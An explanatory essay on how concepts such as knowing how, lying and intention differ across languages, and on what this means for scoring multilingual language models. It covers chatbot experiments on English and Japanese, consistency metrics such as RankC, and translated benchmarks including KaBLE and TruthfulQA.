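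Speakers of other languages agree more closely. Louisa Reins, Alex Wiegmann and colleagues asked people in Russia and the United Kingdom whether someone can lie without saying anything false. Their stories included misleading hints, such as a boy who has eaten a whole cake telling his mother "I had a slice", as well as deceptive actions and statements that took something false for granted. Judgments in the two countries were very similar, and both groups accepted that some indirect deceptions were lies. Philosophers have often defined lying as saying what one believes is false, so both groups use their words for lying more broadly than that definition allows, and in much the same way.

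### Intentions

Researchers have done more cross-cultural work on judgments about intention, because of an experiment that Joshua Knobe published in 2003. In its scenario, the chairman of a company approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will also harm the environment. He says that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make money. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. In Knobe's sample, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme helped the environment instead and the chairman cared just as little, only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally.

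Knobe and Arudra Burra tried the story in Hindi to test whether this pattern comes from the English word "intentionally", which resembles "intention" and may confuse people about which of the two they are judging. The usual Hindi adverb, *jān-būjhkar*, comes from verbs for knowing and understanding and is unrelated to the noun for "intention". Hindi speakers still said more often that the chairman acted intentionally when the side effect was bad.

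In a later experiment, Mizumoto removed the story. He showed people sentences such as "He intentionally harmed the environment" and asked whether the adverb was correct and natural, correct but unnatural, or wrong. A similar contrast between harming and helping appeared in English and Japanese. But he used two Japanese adverbs that can both translate "intentionally", and people accepted the sentence at different rates depending on which one it used. A translator of a test question about intention would have to choose one, and the choice could affect the answers even though both languages show Knobe's effect.

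Philippe Rochat, Erin Robbins and Jason Shepard found much more variation when they tested 11 groups of adults from eight cultures in 2017. In rural communities in Samoa and Vanuatu, the original pattern was reversed, and people were more likely to say that a good side effect was intentional than a bad one. Alone, this result would suggest that the concepts differ. But the researchers ran three follow-up experiments and concluded that the reversal was not due to the meanings of the words. They suggested that it might have come from how participants saw the chairman's status.

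In communities where people expect a high-ranking man to look after others, they may naturally credit him with a good outcome. Participants would then understand the question as Americans do, but imagine a different kind of man. Mizumoto's argument that "knows how to" differs in meaning across languages relied partly on there being no known cultural explanation. In this case, researchers found a cultural explanation only because they looked for one.

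### Offence and harm

It is easy to confuse disagreement about which words are offensive with a difference in the concept of offence itself. Simone Sulpizio and colleagues collected taboo words from 1,046 people in a project covering 13 languages and 17 countries, and other participants then rated the words. In every language, taboo words tended to be very unpleasant, emotionally arousing and rare in writing, but ratings of how taboo and offensive they were varied considerably between countries.

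The shared features suggest that speakers of these languages had a similar kind of word in mind when asked for taboo words. The varying ratings show that a literal translation of an insult may be much milder or harsher than the original. We can't tell from either finding whether the translations of "offensive" apply to the same remarks. To test that, researchers would have to keep the offence the same, for example by describing a speaker who humiliates someone in front of colleagues, and ask people in each language whether the remark was offensive.

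More general moral words may be harder to match across languages. Goddard and Wierzbicka, whom Mizumoto and colleagues quote, argue that "right" and "wrong" are specific to English and have no precise equivalents in many other languages, including many European ones. They say a researcher who asks whether a sense of right and wrong is universal has already assumed an English way of classifying conduct. Their argument is about what the words mean, and speakers of those languages may still condemn the same acts as English speakers. Safety tests, which label requests as harmful or harmless, depend mostly on that agreement about acts.

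### What word statistics measure

Experiments with stories can cover only a few words at a time, but dictionaries and large collections of text can cover thousands. CLICS, a database of word lists, records which meanings share a single word in a language. It lists 38 languages in which one word means both "true" and "certain", from families as far apart as Mayan, Turkic and Indo-European. This is a good reason to be careful when translating "true" into those languages, but it doesn't show that their speakers confuse truth with certainty. English speakers use "know" for both facts and people without confusing the two.

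*Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Gary Lupyan, 2020) uses text to make a more detailed comparison, covering 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. The method relies on word vectors, which are long lists of numbers that a program assigns to words after it processes a large amount of text in one language. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 for words used in very similar contexts.

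To compare "know" with its translation in another language, the researchers start with the English words whose vectors are closest to that of "know". Suppose these include "understand", "learn", "think" and "tell", with similarities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The researchers translate these four words, measure how similar each translation is to the translation of "know", and calculate the correlation between the two sets of similarities. If the second set is 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the correlation is 1, because the neighbours keep the same order and spacing. If it is 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, the correlation is 0. These numbers are invented, and a real comparison uses many more neighbours. The researchers then repeat the calculation starting from the closest words in the other language, and the average of the two correlations is the word's alignment.

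Words for numbers, quantities and family relationships aligned best. Words for common actions, manufactured objects, and natural kinds such as animals and plants aligned much less well. Words aligned better between languages that are related, or whose speakers live near each other or have similar cultures.

In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (2023), Molly Lewis, Aoife Cahill and colleagues studied how whole vocabularies are arranged. They used Wikipedia articles in 35 languages, and English essays that 38,500 speakers of those languages had written for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. The relations between words within one subject area were fairly similar across languages, but the relations between subject areas varied more. For instance, two languages might relate "apple" to "pear" in similar ways but differ in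 how closely they connect fruit with health or religion. Translation can't explain the differences in the essays, because everyone wrote in English. Lewis and her colleagues describe the writers as having "semantic accents" from their native languages.

The later study also found that abstract meanings varied more than concrete ones. This seems partly at odds with the earlier study, in which number words, which are abstract, aligned better than words for animals and tools. The two studies grouped words differently and measured different relations between them, so neither gives a simple ranking of which words translate safely. "Know", "true" and "intentionally" are all abstract, which may be a reason to test them, but we can't predict the results from that alone.

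Word vectors record which words tend to appear near each other, and these patterns can differ between two languages even when speakers apply the words to exactly the same things. If texts in one language mention camels mainly in connection with transport and trade, and texts in another mainly in connection with zoos, the vectors for "camel" would align poorly even though speakers of both languages would use the word for the same animals.

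Words can also appear in similar contexts but differ in meaning. "Cheese" and *syr* probably both appear near words for bread, milk and butter, but this doesn't reveal that only one of them includes cottage cheese. Correlation also ignores overall levels, so the alignment in the invented example was perfect even though every similarity was lower in the second language. "True" and "false" often have similar vectors because people use them in the same kinds of sentence, so vector similarity is a poor guide to whether speakers would call Maria's answer true.

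Mizumoto and colleagues also point out that a language model may internally represent a word and its translation similarly and still give different answers in the two languages, or represent them differently and give the same answers. They add that a representation shared between languages may mostly reflect English, since so much of the training text is in English.

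## Should a language model give the same answer in every language?

In 2024, Mizumoto and colleagues asked four chatbots about Tom, who has studied skiing from a book and videos but has never skied, and Ken, who sings well only because of an operation. Most English speakers say that Tom doesn't know how to ski and that Ken knows how to sing well, while most Japanese speakers say the reverse. If a chatbot answers either question the same way in both languages, it disagrees with most speakers of one of them.

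The researchers named the two standards that conflict here. A model has cross-linguistic consistency if it gives the same answer to the same question in every language. It has folk consistency if its answer in each language matches the one ordinary speakers of that language give. A model can meet both standards on a question about the boiling point of water, but on the question about Tom and Ken it can meet at most one and may meet neither.

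Mizumoto and colleagues also considered whether the models' answers could settle what knowing how to do something is. The four chatbots gave different answers. If they had agreed, philosophers might have treated the shared answer as evidence, because language models learn from far more text than anyone could read.

### Four chatbots and four stories

The researchers ran the tests between June and September 2024 on ChatGPT-4o (OpenAI), Copilot (Microsoft), Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google). They added two stories of their own, one about swimming that resembles Tom's and one about cycling that resembles Ken's. Every question ended with an instruction to answer only yes or no. Chatbots' answers are partly random, so the researchers asked each question in five new chats, and in five more if the first five answers differed.

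Each chatbot produced its own translations, from English into Japanese for Tom's and Ken's stories and from Japanese into English for the other two. The researchers pointed out mistakes and had the chatbot try again, especially if the Japanese question was not a "knows how to" question.

The researchers began with three easy cases, in which the character knows how to solve a puzzle, get to a restaurant or spell "silhouette". In 21 of the 24 combinations of four chatbots, three stories and two languages, the chatbot answered yes every time. Claude answered yes to the English puzzle question in only four chats out of ten. Gemini answered no five times to the English restaurant question, as did Copilot to the Japanese puzzle question. When the researchers asked why, Claude and Gemini replied that the character needed practice, while Copilot's reply showed that it had misunderstood the question,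 so a chatbot can give the same answer five times because of a misreading.

The table gives the number of yes answers to the other four stories.

| Story and language | Most speakers | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3 | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom (skiing), English | no | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Tom (skiing), Japanese | yes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| Swimming, English | no data | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | no usable answer |
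| Swimming, Japanese | no data | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Ken (singing), English | yes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Ken (singing), Japanese | no | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Cycling, English | no data | 0 of 5 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Cycling, Japanese | no data | 4 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

ChatGPT and Claude mostly answered no in both languages, so they were largely consistent, but a program that answered no to everything would be just as consistent. Their answers matched those of English speakers about Tom and those of Japanese speakers about Ken, so neither chatbot applied the English concept or the Japanese concept in both languages. If the answers reflected any concept, it was a stricter one that required both instruction and ability.

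Copilot agreed with the majority of speakers about Tom and Ken in both languages. It answered no all five times on the swimming story, which the researchers expected Japanese speakers to judge the same way they judge Tom's story. Gemini was the least stable. It gave the opposite of the majority answer about Ken in each language.

### GPT-4o at two temperatures

ChatGPT and Copilot both ran on GPT-4o. To find out how that model answered without either company's additions, Mizumoto and colleagues gave the four stories to GPT-4o directly, 20 times in each language at each of two temperatures. Temperature is a setting, here between 0 and 2, that controls how random the choice of each word is. If more than one of the 20 answers differed from the rest, they asked another 80 times.

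GPT-4o always answered no about skiing and swimming, in both languages and at both temperatures (0.5 and 1.0). It always answered yes about cycling in English, but in Japanese it always answered no at 0.5 and answered yes in 12 of 100 runs at 1.0. It always answered no about Ken in Japanese, but in English it answered yes in 21 of 100 runs at 0.5 and 26 of 100 at 1.0.

The researchers describe GPT-4o as mostly folk-consistent about singing and cycling. This description fits cycling, if people judge that story as they judge Ken's, but it overstates how well GPT-4o matches people on singing. GPT-4o answered yes more often in English than in Japanese, as people do, but about three-quarters of its English answers were no, whereas nearly four-fifths of English speakers say yes.

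Newer models have since replaced all of these. An earlier run in March 2024 produced mostly the same answers, so the results were stable for several months, but models released a year or two later may answer differently. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in six languages, but on other tasks. Its German replies to people in distress included a national crisis service that did not appear in any other language, whereas its Romanian text about commemorations read like a translation from English. These findings show how well the model adapts to a country, not how it would judge Tom.

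### What happened when the researchers pointed out the conflict

A chatbot that gave different answers in English and Japanese might have been following each language's usage, or it might have been unreliable. Mizumoto and colleagues tried to find out which by pointing out the conflict. For instance, they told a chatbot that it had answered "No" in other chats and asked, "What is your real answer? Please think again." They did this when a chatbot gave conflicting answers to the same question, to two similar questions (such as one about skiing and one about swimming), or to the same question in two languages.

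When faced with conflicting answers to the same question, no chatbot defended both. ChatGPT and Claude corrected themselves in one direction in some chats and in the other direction in others. When Copilot's answers differed between English and Japanese, it called them inconsistent, although they matched the answers that speakers of each language give. It then resolved the inconsistency differently in different chats. Gemini did defend a difference between the languages three times, always in Japanese, but its reasons were inconsistent or irrelevant.

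The researchers conclude that the chatbots treat a cross-linguistic disagreement as an error to remove. That may be true, but the prompt encouraged it by asking for a "real answer", which implies that one of the two was not real. A more neutral prompt would have shown the chatbot both answers and asked whether both could be correct. The replies are still evidence against Copilot having a settled policy of following each language's speakers, because it dropped that pattern as soon as someone questioned it.

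### Do the answers reveal the developers' policies?

Mizumoto and colleagues nevertheless suspect such a policy. They reason that, because ChatGPT and Copilot started from the same model, the difference between them must come from how OpenAI and Microsoft trained it further. They think OpenAI's training probably favoured cross-linguistic consistency and Microsoft's folk consistency, at least for knowledge-how. They say they can't tell whether either company intended this or it was a by-product of training for other purposes.

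Chance can explain part of the difference between ChatGPT and GPT-4o. ChatGPT answered no about Ken in all five English chats. If its true rate of yes answers were 21%, the same as GPT-4o's at the lower temperature, it would still answer no in all five chats about 31% of the time. Chance can't explain Copilot's five English yes answers about Ken, which would be extremely rare at GPT-4o's rate, or why ChatGPT always answered no about cycling in English while GPT-4o always answered yes.

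However, the wording might explain some differences. All the chatbots read the same English stories about Tom and Ken, but each read its own Japanese translations of them, and its own English versions of the stories about swimming and cycling. When Copilot answered yes about Tom in Japanese and ChatGPT answered no, they were responding to different texts. The researchers could have checked whether the wording mattered by giving each chatbot the other's translation.

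Companies also change a model's answers without training it. A product normally adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't see, and Copilot was running on a setting called "Stricter". The experiment can't separate the effects of such instructions and settings from the effects of further training. Even if training was responsible, it need not reflect any view about language. If a company trained its chatbot to be cautious about saying that people have a skill, the chatbot would answer "no" more often in both languages, which would look like consistency across languages.

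One chatbot's pattern is also easy to overinterpret. If people judge the swimming and cycling stories as the researchers expect, Copilot matched the majority in seven of the eight combinations of story and language. But if each chatbot's answer to each combination were a coin toss, at least one of four chatbots would match the majority in seven or more about 13% of the time. Real answers are less arbitrary, but the misread puzzle question shows that a chatbot can give the same answer five times for a bad reason.

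Larger comparisons do find stable differences between products. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) examined how versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini changed names, festivals and other cultural details when adapting maths problems for seven languages. In every language, Claude replaced the most details and GPT kept the most. Across 2,163 combinations of detail and language, the three made the same type of change 62.5% of the time. With this many cases, the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But they show only what the products do, and inferring a policy would also require evidence of what each developer intended.

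### Why the translations still match

English and Japanese speakers disagree a lot about Tom, but back-translations that Mizumoto and colleagues made with DeepL and ChatGPT-4o suggest that the Japanese question is not a bad translation. They used six Japanese constructions for knowing how and six English sentences, three about mainly intellectual abilities and three about mainly physical ones. If a sentence had not come back as one about knowing how, either the translator would have made a mistake or the original sentence would not have expressed knowing how.

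At least the two main Japanese constructions translated back, and physical skills made no difference. The translations therefore match even though speakers' judgments differ, as with "cheese" and *syr*. For example, Copilot translated Tom's story into Japanese itself and then gave opposite answers to the two versions.

A good translator might use the Japanese for "can", as Japanese speakers usually do when they describe a skill. In Japanese, "Tom can ski" and "Ken can sing well" would get the same verdicts as the English questions do. But "can" is not a general translation of "knows how to". In English, a ski instructor with a broken leg still knows how to ski, although she can't ski this winter. To use "can" only where it fits, the translator of a test with many situations would have to choose the wording item by item, with the intended answer in mind.

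### The case for giving the same answer

Most research on multilingual models assumes that answers should not depend on the language of the question. The reason is obvious for facts, which are the same in every language. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of LLaMA2, an older model from Meta, which correctly named Ottawa as the capital of Canada in English but answered "Toronto" in Chinese. Ottawa could be recovered from the model's middle layers, and the error arose in the last layers, where the model converts its result into the language of the question.

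Errors like this are also unfair, since people who write in some languages get worse help. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) extends the argument from facts to advice. It found that models gave culturally different answers to the same general request for advice when the language changed, and it argues that at least the quality of advice should stay the same. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) argues that a model should not change its stance on a cultural topic just because the language changes, as long as the user's background is the same.

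*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) bases a philosophical argument on Gottlob Frege's theory that the knowledge a sentence conveys depends on what its parts refer to. "Paris" and its Arabic equivalent refer to the same city, so a model should have the same information about Paris whichever name appears. Ai, Ihsani and Kan tested this by replacing the name in an English sentence with its equivalent in another language and checking whether the model completed the sentence in the same way.

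The argument works well for names, but it doesn't cover Tom if "knows how to ski" and its Japanese translation apply to different people. The two questions then differ in reference, and Frege's principle gives no reason to expect the same answer. The arguments from fairness and from stable opinions don't settle the matter either. A Japanese user who gets a true answer to her question has not received worse service, and a model can answer differently about the two phrases without being inconsistent about Tom.

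A better argument for consistency in cases like Tom's is that people and computer systems combine information from several languages. If a ski resort used a model to record which of its seasonal staff know how to ski, and managers asked in both English and Japanese, someone who has only read a book about skiing could appear on one list but not the other. A manager relying on the longer list might then send a beginner onto a steep slope. Giving the same answer in both languages would prevent this, but the answer would be false in one of them.

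### The case for following each language's speakers

The main argument for folk consistency is that giving the same answer in every language can make a model wrong in some of them. If the Japanese phrase correctly applies to Tom, a model that answers no in Japanese is mistaken about him. Giving the same answer in every language would probably also favour English, which dominates the training text, so Japanese users would get judgments based on an English concept in Japanese words. Mizumoto and colleagues add that developers already treat human usage as the standard for language. For example, developers grade machine translation against the work of human translators, and it would be odd to apply a different rule to "knows how to".

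Folk consistency also has problems. About a third of the Japanese participants disagreed with the majority about Tom, and the standard doesn't specify whether a model should always give the majority's answer or sometimes the minority's. Ordinary speakers can also be wrong. If Machery and colleagues are right that people who credit Paul Jones with knowledge have missed something in the story, a model that copied them would repeat their mistake. Folk consistency is therefore a good standard only if there is evidence that speakers' answers reflect what the words mean.

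A model can often avoid the choice. It could tell the resort that Tom has studied how to ski but can't yet do it, which is true in either language. A test that accepts only yes or no rules this out, as does software that needs a single database entry.

Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, found that most multilingual medical tests translate the questions and keep the original answers. Two of these tests extend a Spanish licensing exam into other languages without input from doctors from other countries. But official guidance differs from place to place. To identify patients at high risk of fractures, the American guideline combines bone density with a tool that uses about ten variables, while the tool in German-speaking countries uses about 50 more. Bui and colleagues also describe a chatbot for women in India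 that lost marks because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States.

Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should be the same in every language or reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with each language. About 54% of medical professionals and 61% of language-technology researchers chose the same answer in every language, compared with 19% of anthropologists. The medical respondents also differed by country: 57% of those in the United States chose culturally adapted answers, compared with 35% in Germany. When instructed to answer as medical professionals, eleven language models chose the same answer in every language about 84% of the time, so they were a poor substitute for asking people.

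Respondents to the survey had to choose between two broad positions, so they may have had different kinds of answer in mind. Bui and colleagues point out that a drug works the same way everywhere, whereas advice on screening can properly vary, and that no medical benchmark separates the two. They also found no study testing which approach is better for patients.

These medical differences depend on where the patient is, and language is only a rough guide to that. A question in Spanish might come from Madrid, rural Oaxaca or Buenos Aires. If the patient's location is given, a model can give the same advice in any language. The meaning of the Japanese phrase, however, does not depend on where Tom lives.

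### How researchers score consistency

The most common scores leave no room for a correct difference of this kind. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, introduced a measure called RankC, which recent work such as *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) and *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) still uses. It compares how a model ranks a fixed list of possible answers in two languages, from most to least probable. For a question with *N* possible answers, the score is

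$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \times P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}}$$

*P@j* is the proportion of the top *j* answers in one language that are also among the top *j* in the other. The weights *w<sub>j</sub>* add up to 1 and shrink quickly as *j* grows, so agreement about the most probable answer counts most. RankC for a pair of languages is the average score over all questions.

In an example from Qi and colleagues, a model has to name the original language of *The Godfather*. In English it ranks the answers Italian, English, Russian, and in Spanish it ranks them Italian, Russian, English.

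| *j* | Shared among the top *j* | *P@j* | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Italian | 1/2 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 3 | all three | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The total is 0.88, a high score, even though the model's first choice was wrong both times, since the film's original language is English. Qi and colleagues deliberately measured consistency separately from accuracy, because a model that makes the same mistake in two languages is probably drawing on the same stored information.

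Their experiments support that interpretation. In one, they altered a model to complete an English sentence about Steve Jobs's employer with "Microsoft". The probability of "Apple" relative to "Microsoft" then fell from 93% to 34% in Spanish, which had a fairly high RankC score with English, but only from 99% to 97% in Greek, which had a low score. Average scores were low for all three main models they tested. Among four versions of one model, the largest had about five times as many parameters as the smallest but scored only about two points higher. These models were small by current standards, so the figures themselves are out of date.

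RankC suits a question about a capital city, because there is one correct answer and every language has a name for it. The question about Tom has two possible answers, so the weights are 0.73 for *P@1* and 0.27 for *P@2*. If a model ranks "no" first in English and "yes" first in Japanese, *P@1* is 0 because the top answers differ, and *P@2* is 1 because both lists contain both answers. The score is then 0.27, the lowest possible for a question with two answers. A model that answered "no" in both languages would score 1.

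Suppose 10 out of 100 yes-or-no questions were like Tom's. A model that answered all 100 correctly in both languages would have a RankC of 0.93, and one that answered every question with the same word would have a perfect 1. Training a model to raise this score would push it towards a false answer on those 10 questions in one language or the other.

Other measures have the same effect. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) uses the correlation between the two rankings. For the correct answers about Tom, this would be −1, the worst possible value. *MMA-ASIA* (2025) counts how often a model gives identical answers to questions about Asian cultures across a set of languages, whether or not the answers are correct.

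Wang and colleagues instead used an overlap score, which is the number of facts a model gets right in both languages divided by the number it gets right in at least one. LLaMA2 scored 87% for English and French but 62% for English and Chinese. Each answer is compared with the key for its own language, so the score could accept different answers about Tom if the English key had "no" and the Japanese key "yes". But someone would have to write the Japanese key independently, and in a translated benchmark the key is copied from the English.

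### Translating a test about "know"

Reusing an answer key across languages is especially risky when the test is about knowledge itself. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, an English benchmark that uses questions generated from 13 templates to test whether models can distinguish facts, beliefs and knowledge. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reports that a later version of the study tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the main finding was that models failed to reliably acknowledge a user's false beliefs.

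The answer key relies on "know" being factive, meaning that if James knows the shop is closed, it must be closed. A translator adapting the test for Korean would probably use *algo*, which can also mean "believes". If it does mean that here, the shop could be open even though the sentence about James is true. A model that said it couldn't tell might be reading the Korean correctly, but its answer would count as wrong under a translated key.

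Someone translating "knows" into Japanese would have to choose between *shitte-iru* and *wakatte-iru*. The usual translation of "believes", *shinjiru*, would make a user sound strangely committed to the idea that the shop is closed, which might change a model's reply.

Differences in what a verb means would affect some questions more than others. If a user says she believes the shop is closed and then asks whether she believes it, the answer is yes whatever the verb means, provided the translator uses the same verb in both sentences. The verb's meaning matters when the answer depends on an inference from it, such as concluding that the shop is closed because she knows it is.

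Before translating questions of that type, researchers would need to ask native speakers whether each candidate verb is factive in the sentences the test uses. For example, they could ask whether it makes sense to say that James knows the shop is closed when it is actually open. They would then need to write a new answer key based on speakers' answers to the translated questions. If the Korean and English keys differed on a question, a model that gave the same answer in both languages would be right in one and wrong in the other.

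Even the English answer key involves a philosophical choice. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) sets out five definitions of knowledge and reports a survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, who tended to prefer different ones. Most of the definitions require that what a person knows be true, so these lead to the same answer about James and the shop, but not all of them lead to the same answer about Paul Jones. He knew that his wife was in hospital if knowledge is justified true belief, but not if knowledge requires reaching the truth through intellectual virtue rather than by accident. If a test included his story, its designers would have to decide the right answer separately for each language, including English.

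## Do capability scores carry over from one language to another?

Most capability tests ask for a fact, a calculation or information from a text, so the correct answer is usually the same in every language. If a model scores lower in Basque than in English, the likely cause is a weaker command of Basque or a flaw in the translated test, rather than a difference between the two languages' concepts. The size of the drop varies greatly between languages and depends on how researchers measure it.

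### The same questions about the same articles

*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) tests how much comprehension a model loses when it reads in another language, changing only the language of the text. A model read the same article in English and in another language, such as Aymara, and each time answered the same English questions in English. Translating the questions too could have lowered scores through translation errors, and requiring answers in Aymara could have lowered them because the model had trouble writing Aymara.

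This design also avoids most problems with concepts, since nobody has to translate a question containing "know". But it covers only part of what an Aymara speaker would experience. She would probably ask in Aymara and want the answer in Aymara, and the model could make mistakes at either step.

The articles came from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who publish in more than 1,000 languages. Their translators work from English into their mother tongues and usually live in or near a community that speaks the language. The library gave the researchers matching texts in languages that most tests leave out, such as Aymara and Ayacucho Quechua in South America and Fon in West Africa. However, all the main results concern one publisher's articles, and some translations may be better than others.

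The main experiment used 150 articles in English, Portuguese and 16 other languages, most of which have less digital text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote most of the questions from the English articles, at six levels ranging from whether the text states something to what its author's purpose is. Five other models from five companies answered the questions. The main result uses the three deepest levels, which require the reader to draw inferences or combine parts of the text.

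The researchers scored each answer by the words it shared with an English reference answer. This measure, Token-F1, combines the proportion of the answer's words that appear in the reference (*P*) with the proportion of the reference's words that appear in the answer (*R*):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference answer is "floods destroyed their harvest". A model that gives those words scores 1. The answer "floods ruined their crops" is just as good, but it shares only two of its four words with the reference, so *P*, *R* and the score are all 0.5.

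The average score was 0.456 with English articles, 0.395 with Portuguese and about 0.378 with the other 16 languages. The gap between English and the 16 languages was 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.072 to 0.084), or about 17% of the English score. Da Silva and Eicher point out that a partly matching answer earns a partial score, so this gap doesn't mean that the models got 17% fewer questions right.

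### How much of the gap comes from English wording?

Most of the gap appeared even with Portuguese, which has plenty of digital text. Models scored 0.061 lower with Portuguese articles than with English ones, and the other 16 languages averaged only about 0.016 lower than Portuguese. The models may read Portuguese much less well than English, but the scoring may also favour English. A model that reads "destroyed their harvest" in an English article can copy the phrase, while one that reads the Portuguese has to translate it and may write "ruined their crops".

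The results for different types of question fit this explanation. The gap was 0.242 for questions about a detail stated in the text, where the reference answer is likely to repeat the article's wording, but only 0.044 for questions about the author's purpose. This pattern could also arise because a model can work out an article's purpose from its gist even if it misses details.

da Silva and Eicher acknowledge that counting shared words penalises good paraphrases. They report that measures designed to compare meaning reduced some of these penalties but still showed losses in languages with little digital text. They also asked people to compare pairs of answers that the same model had given to the same question after reading in different languages. When people expressed a preference, they chose the answer based on the better-resourced language in 85 of 138 cases (62%). This supports the existence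 of a gap, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.061 between English and Portuguese comes from wording. To test that, the researchers could write reference answers from the Portuguese articles and then translate them into English.

Differences among the other languages are easier to interpret, because a model has to translate no matter which one it reads. The researchers also gave the models some of the questions without the article, to see how much the article helped.

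| Language of the article | Score compared with Portuguese | Improvement from having the article |
|---|---|---|
| English | +0.061 | 0.147 |
| Swahili | +0.016 | 0.090 |
| Portuguese | 0 | 0.087 |
| Fon | −0.043 | 0.006 |
| Aymara | −0.048 | 0.026 |
| Ayacucho Quechua | −0.059 | 0.016 |

The models scored only slightly better with an article in Fon than with nothing to read, when they could rely only on clues in the questions and what they had learned in training. The figures in the last column are rough because they come from only 36 questions and four of the models, but scores were also lowest in the same three languages in a separate test, where three of the models read passages from FLORES-200, a collection of texts translated into many languages. Scores in that test were lower than in English by 0.300 for Fon, 0.281 for Aymara and 0.238 for Ayacucho Quechua.

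The amount of digital text in a language is only a rough guide to how well models score with articles in that language. Models scored higher with Swahili articles than with Portuguese ones, although the classification the researchers used puts Swahili two classes lower for digital resources. In the main experiment, the average gap from English grew mainly in the two lowest classes: it was between 0.063 and 0.070 in the three best-resourced classes below English, 0.085 in the next class down and 0.104 in the lowest, which contained only Fon.

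Long articles don't seem to have caused the gap. When the models read only the relevant paragraphs of 40 articles, the gap grew from 0.118 to 0.146. It's also unlikely that the gap arose because the models had seen the articles in training, since it was slightly larger for articles published after a model's training data ended (0.086) than for older ones (0.076).

### Common misconceptions in five languages

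Comparisons like this are rare, because most multilingual tests translate the questions as well. TruthfulQA, a widely used English test, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as why chameleons change colour. (They do it to regulate their temperature or to warn off rivals, not to match their background.) Each question comes with lists of correct and incorrect answers. For *Truth Knows No Language*, by Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), professional translators put the whole test into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque.

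The translators kept the questions the same in every language, rather than adapting them to local culture, so that the scores would be comparable. They translated proverbs literally, even when the target language had no such proverb. One question asks what "coma" originally stood for, since some English speakers wrongly believe it is an acronym. The translators added "in English" and explained the supposed acronym in brackets. A Basque reader can understand the question but is unlikely to have come across the misconception.

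Many of the questions also presuppose a place or a date. Researchers had earlier classified 529 of the 817 English questions (65%) as dependent on time or context, and the other 288 as universal. One is about what it is illegal to do to a flag in the United States. Its Galician translation is a useful test of whether a model can answer a question about American law in Galician, but it doesn't test whether the model repeats misconceptions common in Galicia.

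Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested 12 publicly downloadable models from Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 families and Google's Gemma 2 family. Six were base models, which have only learned to continue text. The other six were instruct models, which had received further training, called post-training, to follow instructions. The table shows the average scores of the six instruct models by two automatic methods. It also shows the results for two of these models when people marked their answers to 100 questions.

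| Language | Judged by another model | Multiple choice | Gemma 2 27B, marked by people | Llama 3 8B, marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76.5% | 57.7% | 73% | 67% |
| Spanish | 72.2% | 57.5% | 73% | 61% |
| Catalan | 69.1% | 57.1% | 71% | 63% |
| Galician | 67.1% | 58.2% | 72% | 51% |
| Basque | 55.1% | 51.7% | 62% | 34% |

The multiple-choice score measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answers compared with the incorrect ones. On this measure, models scored slightly higher in Galician than in English, and 6 points lower in Basque. When the models wrote their own answers and another model judged them, they scored 9 points lower in Galician than in English, and 21 points lower in Basque. The judge agreed with human markers much more closely than the multiple-choice score did, so the larger gaps are probably more accurate. A model may be able to pick out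 a correct Basque sentence from a list more easily than it can write one.

The gap also depended on the model. People judged 73% of Gemma 2 27B's English answers truthful and 62% of its Basque ones, though with only 100 questions, part of this difference could be due to chance. Llama 3 8B and the much larger Llama 3 70B both scored 67% in English, but in Basque they scored 34% and 48%, a difference that an English test alone would not have shown.

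Both model families are now old, and results for Basque may have improved since. In da Silva and Eicher's reading study, the combined average for Basque and Portuguese implies a gap of about 0.065 between Basque and English, hardly more than the gap for Portuguese. But those models read Basque and answered in English, which is easier than answering in Basque, so comparing the two studies can't show how much of the difference in their results is due to better models.

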